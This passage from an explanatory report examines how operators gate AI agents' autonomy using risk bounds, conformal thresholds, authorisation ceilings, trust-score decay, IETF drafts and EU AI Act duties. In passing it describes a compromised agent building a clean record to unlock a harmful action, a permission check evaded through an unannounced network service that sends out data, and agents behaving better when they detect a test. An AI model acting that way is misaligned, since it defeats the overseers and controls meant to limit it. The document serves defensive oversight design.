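The last term allows for chance. The 400 is four rounds times three possible values of k, divided by a 3% chance that a bound fails. The system sets k, the number of similar questions it uses, to 128, 256 or 512, whichever gives the highest bound. It reserves 3 percentage points of the budget for failed bounds and 2 for information that the two confidence measures leave out. A budget of 33% therefore leaves 28%, so the system acts if the bound is at least 72%.

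| Benchmark | Budget | Share of questions acted on | Accuracy when acting | Budget used | Accuracy of a matched confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 31% | 28% | 88.9% | 10% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 71% | 93.9% | 12% | 93.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 76% | 97.1% | 11% | 96.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 84% | 96.4% | 9% | 96.5% |

The last column shows results for a plain threshold on the models' confidence, tuned to act on about the same share of questions. That threshold was equally accurate, so the local bound didn't pick better questions. When Wang and colleagues instead tuned a confidence threshold to stay within the same budget, it acted on 97% to 100% of questions and used 19% to 76% of the budget.

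The low budget use is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose each budget so that the system would use at most about 10% of it on training data. An operator willing to accept wrong actions on 31% of questions has little reason to send 72% of the questions to a person. The system's advantage is that the operator can set the limit in advance and inspect the assumptions behind it, including the assumption that similar questions have similar success rates.

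The bound is also too loose for severe failures. Even if all 512 similar answers were right, the allowance for chance would limit the bound to 92.3%, so the system can't act with a budget below about 12.7%. Reducing that allowance to 1 in 5,000 would take about 75 million similar cases.

Zhang and colleagues found another problem with budgets when they limited the total risk an agent could take during a task. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure rose from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once an agent had exhausted its budget, the gate used checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

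### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples with known answers, without requiring the model's confidence to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

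A language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 similar situations, labelled the right option in each, and recorded the model's confidence in that option.

Suppose the robot should succeed at least 85% of the time. The software ranks the 400 confidences from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. If a new situation comes from the same distribution, the confidence in its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The probability that it reaches the threshold is at least 341/401, just over 85%. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. If only one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks the person to choose. Ren and colleagues lower the threshold slightly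 so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected.

When KnowNo uses a worse language model, it asks for help more often but doesn't fail more often. In a kitchen task, it asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, but its plans were right about equally often. In a sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than simpler methods.

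The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also holds only on average, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time overall could still fail at most of the difficult tasks. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 by the same ranking argument takes at least 4,999 labelled examples. With fewer, every option stays on the list and the robot always asks.

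An agent's own actions affect what it sees next, so its steps aren't independent cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task. KnowNo calibrates whole sequences of steps, using the lowest confidence in each sequence. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) likewise calibrates on complete runs of agents that use tools. Changing how randomly a model chooses its words can invalidate the threshold even if the tasks stay the same, according to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

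A more recent robot system, described in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), tests each possible threshold on complete tasks. It keeps the thresholds with few enough failures to support the required success rate, then chooses the one that leads to the fewest requests for help. The robot met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of the three models tested, it asked for help at 49% of its decision points and succeeded in 72.0% of tasks, compared with 65.5% when it asked equally often at random. The help came from another trained program, not a person, and the target success rates ranged from 35% to 80%, far below what would be needed where a failure could be severe.

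### If the losses are guesses

A cut-off of 700 or 90 points has no stated failure rate, so an operator can't work out which losses it suits. SAFEFLOW's threshold of 0.98 is right if a failure costs 50 times as much as asking, for example $100 for a failure and $2 for an interruption. An operator can therefore see that 0.98 is too low when a failure could delete a database.

A defender of trust scores could reply that the $10,000 loss is also a guess. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that the costs of errors and reviews may be uncertain or depend on the situation. If the true loss is $100,000, the threshold should be 1 in 50,000, and the number of clean trials needed rises tenfold.

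But a wrong guess matters only if it changes the decision. If the retailer thinks a severe failure would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, the threshold lies between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25,000. An agent with 1,000 clean trials and a uniform prior should ask anywhere in that range. The exact loss matters only for an agent whose estimated failure rate lies between those two rates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) tested the effect of wrong costs in a different problem, deciding when a program should call a language model. Random variation of about 30% in the price of a call raised total costs by less than 5%, and much larger variation raised them by 15% to 20%. This is only partly reassuring. Random errors can cancel out, but a retailer that underestimates the cost of a deleted database makes the same mistake every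 time.

Underestimating a loss is also more expensive than overestimating it. If the retailer assumes $10,000 and the true loss is $100,000, an agent just below the threshold acts alone at an expected loss of almost $20, when asking would have cost $2. If the true loss is $1,000, an agent just above the threshold asks, and the retailer pays $2 to avoid an expected loss of about 20 cents. An operator unsure of the loss should therefore lean towards the higher figure, as long as the extra questions don't wear out its reviewers.

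A retailer can check its estimate of an error's cost against past repair bills and refunds, and use the same method for a new kind of action. Costs are harder to estimate for harms without an agreed price, such as exposing customers' medical records. For these, an operator may prefer a hard gate to debating a dollar figure.

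## When the agent changes after it was authorised

Even a well-chosen threshold is little use if the estimate is based on a different agent's record. Suppose the retailer's agent has issued 300 refunds without a problem, and the retailer then switches to a newer model. The agent keeps its name and login, but the old model issued those 300 refunds.

An agent's reliability depends on more than its model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also lists the system prompt, the sampling settings, the retrieved documents, and the filters, caching and routing around the model. An agent's track record can also stop applying when none of these change, for example if customers start asking for partial refunds instead of full ones.

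A newer model isn't always better at the same task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models as judges of search results and found that some new versions did much worse than their predecessors with the same prompt. The operator may not know that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June. An effect that averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it, although a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

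### What an authorisation is tied to

A permission usually stays in force until somebody withdraws it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant of permissions should fix three things at the start:

- a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent could ever have under the grant
- the permissions that are active at first, which must lie within the ceiling
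- a list of the kinds of change that the grant can survive

The retailer might set a ceiling of $500 per refund, start the agent at $50, and allow changes to the product catalogue but not to the model. If the model changes, the agent no longer counts as the one the retailer approved, so the software suspends the grant before the next refund, even if that refund is for only $10.

Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. The examples here use the refund agent.

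| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, skills or memory | A new model version | Reassess the agent; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools and access | A new payment service | Recalculate the permissions; reduce them or request a new grant |
| Delegation | A second agent makes the payments | Give the second agent only what its part of the task needs |
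| Phase of the task | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Require separate permission for the new phase |
| Trusted information | The agent saves a customer's email as a standing rule | Track where the rule came from; review serious actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody switches off the approval step | Block actions; allow changes only from outside the agent's control |

The easiest change to miss is a change of phase, such as when a programming agent finishes testing code and starts publishing it. Its model and tools may be identical, but its next action can affect other people. A rule that ends the grant only when the list of tools changes would leave the grant in place. Ending it whenever any byte changes would be too strict, because even harmless edits would stop the agent.

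### Why good performance can't raise the ceiling

Below the ceiling, the software can reduce permissions at any time, but it can extend them only if the evidence about the agent meets a set condition. A run of correct refunds could raise the agent's limit from $50 to $200 and later to $500. Raising it above the $500 ceiling would take a new grant from a person, however long the agent's record.

The reason is that an agent often produces the evidence about itself. A compromised agent could issue small, flawless refunds until it qualified for the large one that an attacker wanted, much as the sellers of the fake painting built up their eBay ratings. Zhang and Zhang prove that a fixed ceiling contains this risk. Under their assumptions, each set in this chain lies within the next:

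actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling

The proof doesn't rely on the evidence rule, so even completely fabricated evidence can't take the agent past the ceiling. But if good performance can remove the last limit, the operator is guaranteed only that the agent will stay within what the top tier allows, even while it is still in the bottom tier. AWS's top tier gives full access, so by this argument only AWS's written policies could serve as a ceiling.

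The proof requires software outside the agent's control that checks every protected action and correctly identifies what each action does. Zhang and Zhang give an example where this requirement isn't met. An agent has permission to run tests locally and no tool that can reach the network. Its setup then loads a new network service without notifying the checking software, and the agent runs its usual tests with the output routed to that service. The software approves what looks like a local test, and data goes out over the network. The ceiling also limits each effect separately, so if it permits both reading a secret and sending a message, it doesn't prevent the agent from sending the secret.

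People also use track records when they issue new grants, and a defender of earned autonomy could raise this as an objection. The argument allows this and rules out only an automatic increase. Requiring a person's decision helps only if that person examines the evidence. Zhang and Zhang offer no method for choosing the ceiling, and they haven't measured how often their rules would suspend an agent needlessly.

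They also point out that evidence accumulates, so an agent's active permissions tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. They suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. The agent can earn the permission back, so this reduces accidental harm but not the worst-case harm.

### When old or sandbox evidence counts

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, also uses a fixed ceiling but describes the evidence in more detail. A test result is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the agent and its circumstances still match the conditions of the test. After the agent's model changes, an old result can still be valid but no longer applicable.

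In a Beta model of reliability, this distinction determines which trials to count. Suppose the agent completed 300 refunds before its prompt changed and 20 after, all without failure. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.9% if all 320 count and 13.3% if only the last 20 do.

Shajari describes three responses to such a change. The operator can withdraw risky permissions until there is new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the earlier tests explicitly covered this kind of change. In a test with a simulated trading agent, the agent stayed the same but the market entered conditions that its evaluation hadn't covered. The software cut the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped live trading, then restored the permissions when normal conditions returned.

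The promotion rule applies whenever new permissions would allow even one request that the old ones didn't allow. Raising the refund limit therefore counts as a promotion even if the agent loses another permission at the same time. The operator collects evidence over a period and uses only the evidence that is valid at the end of that period and applies to the agent as it is then. The policy can also require a minimum period, stress tests, no critical violations or a person's approval. These conditions are necessary for a promotion but don't guarantee one.

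The agent can't judge its own evidence. Shajari recommends taking evidence from protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers, and promoting the agent separately for each ability. Good analysis of the market, for example, is not evidence that an agent can place orders safely.

Sandbox results are evidence only about the conditions the sandbox reproduces. Simulated trading can show that an agent respects its limits, but not how it copes with partly filled orders or a failure in the broker's system. Shajari would therefore let an agent that succeeds in a sandbox start with small, closely watched live actions instead of allowing it to act up to the full ceiling. An agent that can tell a test from real work may also behave better in the test, and the model doesn't account for this.

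The experiments covered the loss and recovery of permissions, but not promotion from a lower starting level. The software also received each change directly as input, so the results don't show how quickly an operator would notice one.

### The Wilson bound

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that decides which of two contradictory claims a group of agents should keep in its shared memory. One input is each agent's trust, the share of its earlier claims that an outside check found correct. An agent with one correct claim out of one would have a perfect score, so for high-stakes decisions the software uses a more cautious figure, the lower end of the Wilson interval.

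This is the lowest true success rate p that is compatible with the record, in the sense that the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors above p. For n correct claims out of n, the observed rate is 1, so

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p = n/(n + 3.84). Ten correct claims out of ten give 10/13.84, or 0.72. With one error in ten claims, the full formula gives 0.60. An agent needs 73 correct claims in a row to reach 0.95.

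The Wilson bound uses no prior, but it is close to the Bayesian bound with a uniform prior at the same confidence level. The factor 1.96 in the Wilson bound corresponds to 97.5% one-sided confidence. At that level, the uniform-prior bound for ten clean refunds is a success rate of 71.5%, compared with 76% at the 95% level used earlier. The Wilson and uniform-prior bounds are both far below the raw success rate of 100%.

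The formula doesn't work for an agent with no record, whose trust the software sets at 0.5. If a gate used 0.5 for newcomers and the Wilson bound for everyone else, an agent's first correct claim would lower its score from 0.5 to 0.21, and it would need four correct claims in a row to get back above 0.5. A high-stakes gate should refuse agents with no record.

Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate record for each domain, so that a reputation in one field does not carry over to another. An agent with an excellent record in programming still starts at 0.5 in medicine.

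### Moving a score or discounting the counts

Trust in this design also fades with time. Every 30 days without new evidence, the gap between an agent's trust and 0.5 halves:

new trust = 0.5 + (old trust − 0.5) × 0.5^(days/30)

Microsoft's deductions for idle agents also change the score itself, whereas Ou's gateway gives old answers less weight. A Beta model can give old results less weight by halving its counts of successes and failures every 30 days without changing the prior. The table compares the two methods for an agent that stops working after 100 correct actions.

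| Days idle | Trust moved towards 0.5 | Successes still counted | Beta mean success rate | 95% lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 0.75 | 50 | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| 60 | 0.63 | 25 | 96.3% | 89.1% |
| 90 | 0.56 | 12.5 | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| 180 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 71.9% | 31.1% |

After 30 days, the idle agent has a trust of 0.75, the same as an agent that got 25 of its last 100 actions wrong, even though nobody has seen the idle agent make a mistake. The Beta model represents the age of the evidence mostly as greater uncertainty. Its mean falls by one percentage point in the first month, while its lower bound falls by almost three.

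Moving the score also helps bad agents. If an agent got only 20 of 100 actions right, a month of idleness raises its trust from 0.20 to 0.35. Discounting the counts instead raises its mean only from 20.6% to 21.2%.

Discounting also makes the estimate respond faster to new results when the agent resumes work. With the full record of 100 successes, one failure lowers the mean from 99.0% to 98.1%. After 60 days idle, one failure lowers the mean from 96.3% to 92.9%.

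Another version, like the forgetting factor in the Beta reputation system, discounts the counts at each new trial instead of by the calendar, which limits how much evidence an agent can build up. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), which models how agents update their beliefs about facts, suggests multiplying old evidence by 0.99 each time. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the limit for a factor of γ as 1/(1 − γ) trials, which is 100 here. With that limit, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would stay at or above 2.9% even for an agent that never failed. To be able to show a rate below 1%, the operator would need a factor of about 0.997, which makes the estimate slower to react.

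One way to avoid this trade-off is to keep two records. *AECG* (2026), a system that manages agents' skills, keeps one pair of counts that never fades and another that does. Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of 500 tasks and then, after an unnoticed change, in only 80% of the next 20. The permanent counts still give a mean of 97%, but the fading counts, with a factor of 0.95, give about 83%. The gap between the two means suggests that something may have changed.

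### When to start again from zero

Gradual discounting suits gradual or unnoticed change, but it works badly when the operator knows which day the agent changed. Suppose the retailer replaces the model after 500 correct refunds, and the new one gets two of its first ten wrong. If the counts halve every 30 days, the next day's estimate of the success rate is still 99.4%. If the retailer starts again from a uniform prior, the estimate is 75%.

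A full reset is therefore better when a known change could affect how often the agent fails and the operator has no good evidence that the new version is at least as reliable. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires a full reset whenever a provider releases a new model version. The operator must suspend the agent, discard its baseline of normal behaviour, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. There are no exceptions for agents in the two highest-risk tiers.

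But if every small edit triggered a reset, a frequently updated agent would never leave probation. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the old system's failure history as evidence about a replacement that its makers think is better. The retailer could do something similar by stating the probability that an update changed nothing.

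Suppose an agent has handled 500 refunds without a failure, and a Bayesian model assigns a 90% probability that a small edit to the agent's prompt had no effect. If the edit did have an effect, the model treats every failure rate as equally likely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate then jumps from 0.6% to 50%, because the remaining 10% probability is spread over all failure rates, including very high ones. After ten refunds without a failure under the new prompt, the bound is back to about 0.6%, since an agent with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then.

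A slightly worse agent is harder to detect. If the retailer assumes that the change either had no effect or raised the failure rate to exactly 2%, it needs 46 clean refunds before it can again be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. For severe failures, the result depends mostly on the stated confidence, as it did for the new version of the self-driving car.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that even after a full reset, an operator can often reuse the task definitions, correct answers and scoring methods, as well as evidence about parts of the system that haven't changed. The retailer could run its 500 old refund requests through the new agent in a sandbox and compare the proposed payments with the correct ones. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded cases like this at every update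 and logging the exact model version with each decision. Since a provider can change a model without changing its name, the retailer should also replay some of the cases on a regular schedule.

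## Sharing trust scores between organisations, and what makes a decision defensible

A retailer can build up a record for its own agent, but it may also have to deal with other companies' agents. Suppose a supplier's agent asks to change the retailer's delivery schedule. The retailer has no record of this agent, although other companies may have worked with it for a year. One proposal from 2026 would let the agent carry a trust score. Another would standardise how an organisation calculates trust from its own records.

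Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each has a single author, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard.

### A score that travels with the agent

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 1 that an agent would carry in a signed identity document. AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. A trust provider calculates the score, timestamps it and signs the document. The retailer checks the signature and the age of the score, and applies its own threshold. The signature shows who issued the score and that nobody has altered it, but not that the score is right.

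The document also places the agent in one of three "trust tiers", which describe how well somebody has verified its identity, not how well it behaves, so a fully verified agent can still have a score of 0.30.

Hood defines the meaning of only three scores: 0 is no trust, 0.5 is too little evidence to judge, and 1 is maximum trust. New agents should get a score between 0.40 and 0.60. Each provider chooses its own formula, so two providers can give the same agent different scores.

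In Hood's example, an agent has a score of 0.78, based on marks of 0.95 for its origin, 0.80 for technical proof of how it ran, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance. The unweighted average of these marks is 0.825, so the score comes from some other formula. Weighting behaviour at 52% and each of the others at 16% gives 0.78, but so does weighting technical proof at 80% and behaviour at 20%. If the behaviour mark fell to 0.20, the score would drop to 0.52 with the first set of weights and to 0.68 with the second.

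Hood recommends that providers publish their methods and that a low mark for origin or technical proof dominate the total. But a provider can keep its formula secret and still follow the specification.

Hood also suggests age limits for scores, from 24 hours for reading data to 30 seconds for a purchase. But providers may wait up to five minutes between updates for agents that make purchases, and at that pace a score is recent enough only 10% of the time. The time stamp records when the provider calculated the score, so a score from ten seconds ago can depend entirely on last year's behaviour.

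### Nomotic's fixed adjustments

Hood's company, Nomotic, publishes a scoring rule for its own permission software. Every agent starts at 0.5, and Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* lists these default adjustments:

| Event | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Successful action | +0.01 |
| Action blocked as a violation | −0.05 |
| Action interrupted | −0.03 |
| Warning that behaviour has changed | −0.02 or −0.05 |
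| Person revokes an approval | −0.05 |
| Each idle hour | 0.01 towards 0.5 |

The score rises with each success and falls with each violation by the same amounts as in Microsoft's Rust package, divided by 1,000. If nothing else changes the score, it again stays level when one action in six is a violation. Nomotic defends the 5:1 ratio of penalty to reward by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successes prevent. That argument would support a ratio of 50:1, at which the score would stay level when about 2% of actions are violations.

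Nomotic also claims that the ratio stops agents from building trust with easy actions before attempting a dangerous one. But an agent that completes only easy actions never incurs the penalty. Its trust score rises above 0.7 after 21 of them, and the software then allows some borderline actions without a person's review.

Agents with scores below 0.3 need approval for everything. If the idle adjustment works in both directions, as the list implies, a weekend without work brings even a score of zero back to 0.5. By default, though, the score can shift the software's overall assessment of an action by at most 10%.

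### Progressive Trust's five measures

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a method for use within one organisation. Its evidence comes from a log that the controlling software signs and the agent can't edit. Every measure starts at 0.5, and the total is a weighted average of the measures.

| Measure | What raises it | Weight | Half-life when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
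| Self-assessment | Confidence in actions that the policy then permits | 30% | 60 days |
| Judgement | Asking for help when a person agrees it was needed | 25% | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | Reaching the stated goal | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | Rarely having to reverse its own changes | 15% | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Changing its approach after a refusal | 10% | 45 days |

Only precision has a complete formula:

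precision = 1 − min(1, reversal rate/0.05)

In Sato's worked example, an agent reverses one of 47 changes, or 2.1%. The formula gives 0.57, but the draft prints 0.90. For most other events, Sato gives labels such as "strongly negative" instead of numbers. The rules for idle agents also conflict, because one forbids any score from rising without new evidence while another moves scores below 0.5 back up towards 0.5.

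Some of the measures depend on things other than the agent's reliability. If the agent confidently issues a wrong refund that the policy permits, its self-assessment score goes up. If a person approves a request for help in under 30 seconds, the software treats the request as trivial and lowers the agent's judgement score, even if the agent was right to ask and the reviewer rushed.

The software recommends a promotion only if all five measures reach their thresholds over at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the log contains no strongly negative event from the last 30 days. Even if all 20 sessions passed without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 13% with a uniform prior.

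A single measure can rest on even less evidence. Sato's example agent is promoted after 30 sessions, but it asked for help only three times. The software counts sessions instead of requests, so it no longer marks the agent's judgement score as low-confidence. Even if all three requests were justified, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence only that more than 47% of such requests are justified.

A person must approve and sign every promotion. But an organisation can write a policy that, for example, gives an agent access to health records once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgement score reaches 0.70. This access needs no new approval, but it stays within limits that a person set earlier. Oddly, an organisation can automate the least urgent reductions, while the most urgent must wait for a person.

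### Four requirements for a defensible decision

Suppose the supplier's agent cancels a delivery by mistake, and an auditor asks the retailer why the agent was allowed to. To defend the decision, the retailer should have records that let an outsider repeat the calculation, which would expose errors such as Sato's 0.90. The retailer should also be able to state how often decisions like this one turn out wrong. A critic should be able to replace an assumption and see whether the decision changes, and a named person should have accepted the risk.

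| Requirement | AGTP-TRUST | Progressive Trust |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can recompute it | Only if the provider releases its formula and evidence | Partly: the log is signed, but most events have no numerical value |
| Its error rate is stated | No | No |
| Its assumptions can be challenged | Only if the provider publishes them | Yes for the weights, which the record must include |
| A named person answers for it | Not required: a provider signs the score, and the retailer sets its own rules | Yes for promotions, but not for each automatic gain in data access |

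If an organisation publishes several formulas, as Microsoft did with the three conflicting rules in its toolkit, the retailer also has to record which one it used. For common failures, a Beta model can meet the first three requirements. Its prior may be arbitrary, but an auditor can see it and try another. The model can't meet the fourth, because somebody still has to decide that the risk is acceptable.

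### How lenders test a secret formula

Hood compares trust providers to credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax, which also use proprietary formulas. But a lender can test a credit score without knowing its formula, because the lender later learns which borrowers defaulted.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 borrowers with scores near 700, and 2% of them default within two years. If 10% of borrowers near 600 default, the score ranks people usefully, and the lender can weigh each rate against its profit on a loan. If 5% of next year's borrowers near 700 default, the lender knows that a score near 700 no longer indicates the same risk. The US rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act count a scoring system as statistically sound only if its makers derived it from data on good and bad borrowers and its users revalidate it periodically.

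The same rules require a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender has to name the main factors behind the decision, such as late payments on other loans, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A refusal that said only "Your agent has 0.64 and needs 0.70" would not meet that standard.

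Lenders often define a default as falling 90 days behind on a payment, but agent scores have no agreed equivalent. One trust provider could count blocked actions while another counts customers' complaints. Neither draft requires organisations to report whether an allowed action later proved harmful. An agent is also a less stable subject for a score than a borrower, because its model can be replaced overnight. Hood mentions that credit bureaus have procedures for disputes and corrections, but doesn't set one out for agents.

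Even with good reporting, providers would not know whether the actions a gate blocked would have gone wrong, just as a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Providers could fill part of this gap in the data by having experts judge a sample of blocked actions.

The best argument for sharing scores is that it makes them easier to validate. If 10,000 agents each took 1,000 actions, and one action in 10,000 led to a severe failure, a provider would see about 1,000 severe failures. No single retailer could collect that much evidence. The failures might not be independent, because many of the agents would use the same few models, but the provider could at least check whether agents with higher scores failed less often.

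### Readable reasons and checkable probabilities

The main advantage of a trust score in a dispute is that people can follow how it is calculated. Under Nomotic's rule, the supplier could learn that its agent lost 0.05 for a blocked action on Tuesday and needs a few more successes to regain its old score. The supplier would not learn from this why the threshold is 0.7 or how risky an agent with a score of 0.64 is.

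A simple probability model can give an equally concrete answer. An operator who requires 95% confidence in a failure rate below 2% can tell the owner of an agent with 100 clean operations that another 48 clean operations would be enough. But people may misread the 95% as the chance that the agent will make no mistakes. More complicated models are harder to explain. Ou's gateway, for example, combines many earlier answers according to their similarity to the new request, so there may be no single event that explains a decision.

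A Bayesian model of reliability gives the operator predictions that can be checked against outcomes. If it estimates a failure rate of 2%, then 5,000 independent actions should produce about 100 failures, give or take 20. If there are 180, the estimate was too low. This check is much less useful for severe failures, because they are rarer. If the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, then 5,000 actions would probably include no failures, and there would often be none even if the true rate were twice that.

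An operator can use both points and probabilities. Statisticians can fit a credit score's weights to past defaults and convert the result into points that a loan officer can read. An organisation with enough recorded outcomes could do the same for agents by keeping a scale of 0 to 1,000 and publishing the observed failure rate for each range of scores.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest relevant rules in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside these rules, but they could apply if the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants or decide who may buy on credit.

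Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

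Providers have a separate duty to monitor their systems after sale. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, they still need a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but delayed their application. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and is now 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

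Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher keeps up to date.

Both articles require more than a person who clicks "approve", so a retailer that relies on human oversight should be able to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate or favours scores over probability models.

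### Evidence plus a recorded authorisation

The two critics of the ten-approvals rule, Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, published a design in June that requires both evidence and a person's authorisation. An agent starts each skill by observing, then drafts in a sandbox, then drafts for approval, and finally acts alone. The first step needs only an observation period and a person's authorisation. For each later step, the software divides the agent's work into blocks of equal size and calculates the correction rate:

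correction rate = outputs that needed a correction/outputs in the block

For an agent to be promoted, its latest correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than the rate three blocks earlier. If the organisation has a validated quality score, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the software records this. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

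The promotion rule requires an agent to need fewer corrections than it did three blocks ago, so an agent that never needs correcting would never be promoted. An agent whose reliability never changes meets this condition less than half the time, and only by luck. Weber and Taneja's pilot didn't test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had one language model grade another's writing.

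Tired reviewers also make fewer corrections, which is a more serious problem. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting occasional errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

The retailer could also use the planted errors to adjust its estimate. Suppose an employee corrects 2% of the agent's refunds but catches only 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30%. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the agent's failure rate is nearer 2%/0.3, or 6.7%. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share the employee catches. With a uniform prior for that share, the 90% credible range for the failure rate runs from about 4% to 12%. The person who authorises the promotion should see that range next to the 2%.

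## The same four agent records under each rule

The rules are easiest to compare when they all use the same evidence. Suppose the retailer has four agents with these records:

- A: 10 clean actions
- B: 300 clean actions
- C: 300 clean actions, then one severe breach, such as sending customers' card details to an outsider
- D: 300 actions with a minor failure in every tenth one, such as a $40 refund to the wrong customer

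These records are invented. They illustrate how the rules calculate and are not evidence of how agents behave in deployment.

In each record, all the actions are of the same kind, and somebody checks every outcome. The other assumptions differ by rule:

- Microsoft's Rust rule uses its default points, without the deduction for idle hours, which an operator can switch off.
- For Microsoft's moving average, C has full marks before the breach, which counts as one zero for security.
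- For AWS's tiers, clean actions earn full marks on all five measures.
- For SAFEFLOW, every operation has a weight of 1, every failure counts as a violation, and the prior is uniform.
- The zero-failure rule tolerates a failure rate of 2%, so it requires 149 clean actions in a row. The counter keeps running after a promotion.
- For the cost rule, a failure costs $10,000 and a review costs $2, so the mean failure rate must be below 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. The prior is again uniform.

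| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Rust rule | 600, standard | 1,000, verified partner | 950, verified partner | 950 to 1,000, verified partner |
| Microsoft's moving average | Not calculated | Not calculated | 975, verified partner | Not calculated |
| AWS's tiers | Probation | Autonomous | Undefined | Undefined: trusted or autonomous |
| SAFEFLOW, mean above 0.98 | 0.917, no promotion | 0.990, promotion | 0.980, demotion, but qualifies for promotion | 0.892, no promotion |
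| Zero failures at 2% | Ask | Act alone | Ask | Ask |
| Cost rule, below 0.02% | 8.3%, ask | 0.33%, ask | 0.66%, ask | 10.3%, ask |

docs.rs' *Enum TrustTier* gives the tier limits for the Rust package, and docs.rs' *agentmesh 4.0.0* lists the same limits for a later release. The package also has a simpler yes-or-no check, which by default requires only 500 points. All four agents pass it, as would an agent with no record at all.

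### The undefined cells

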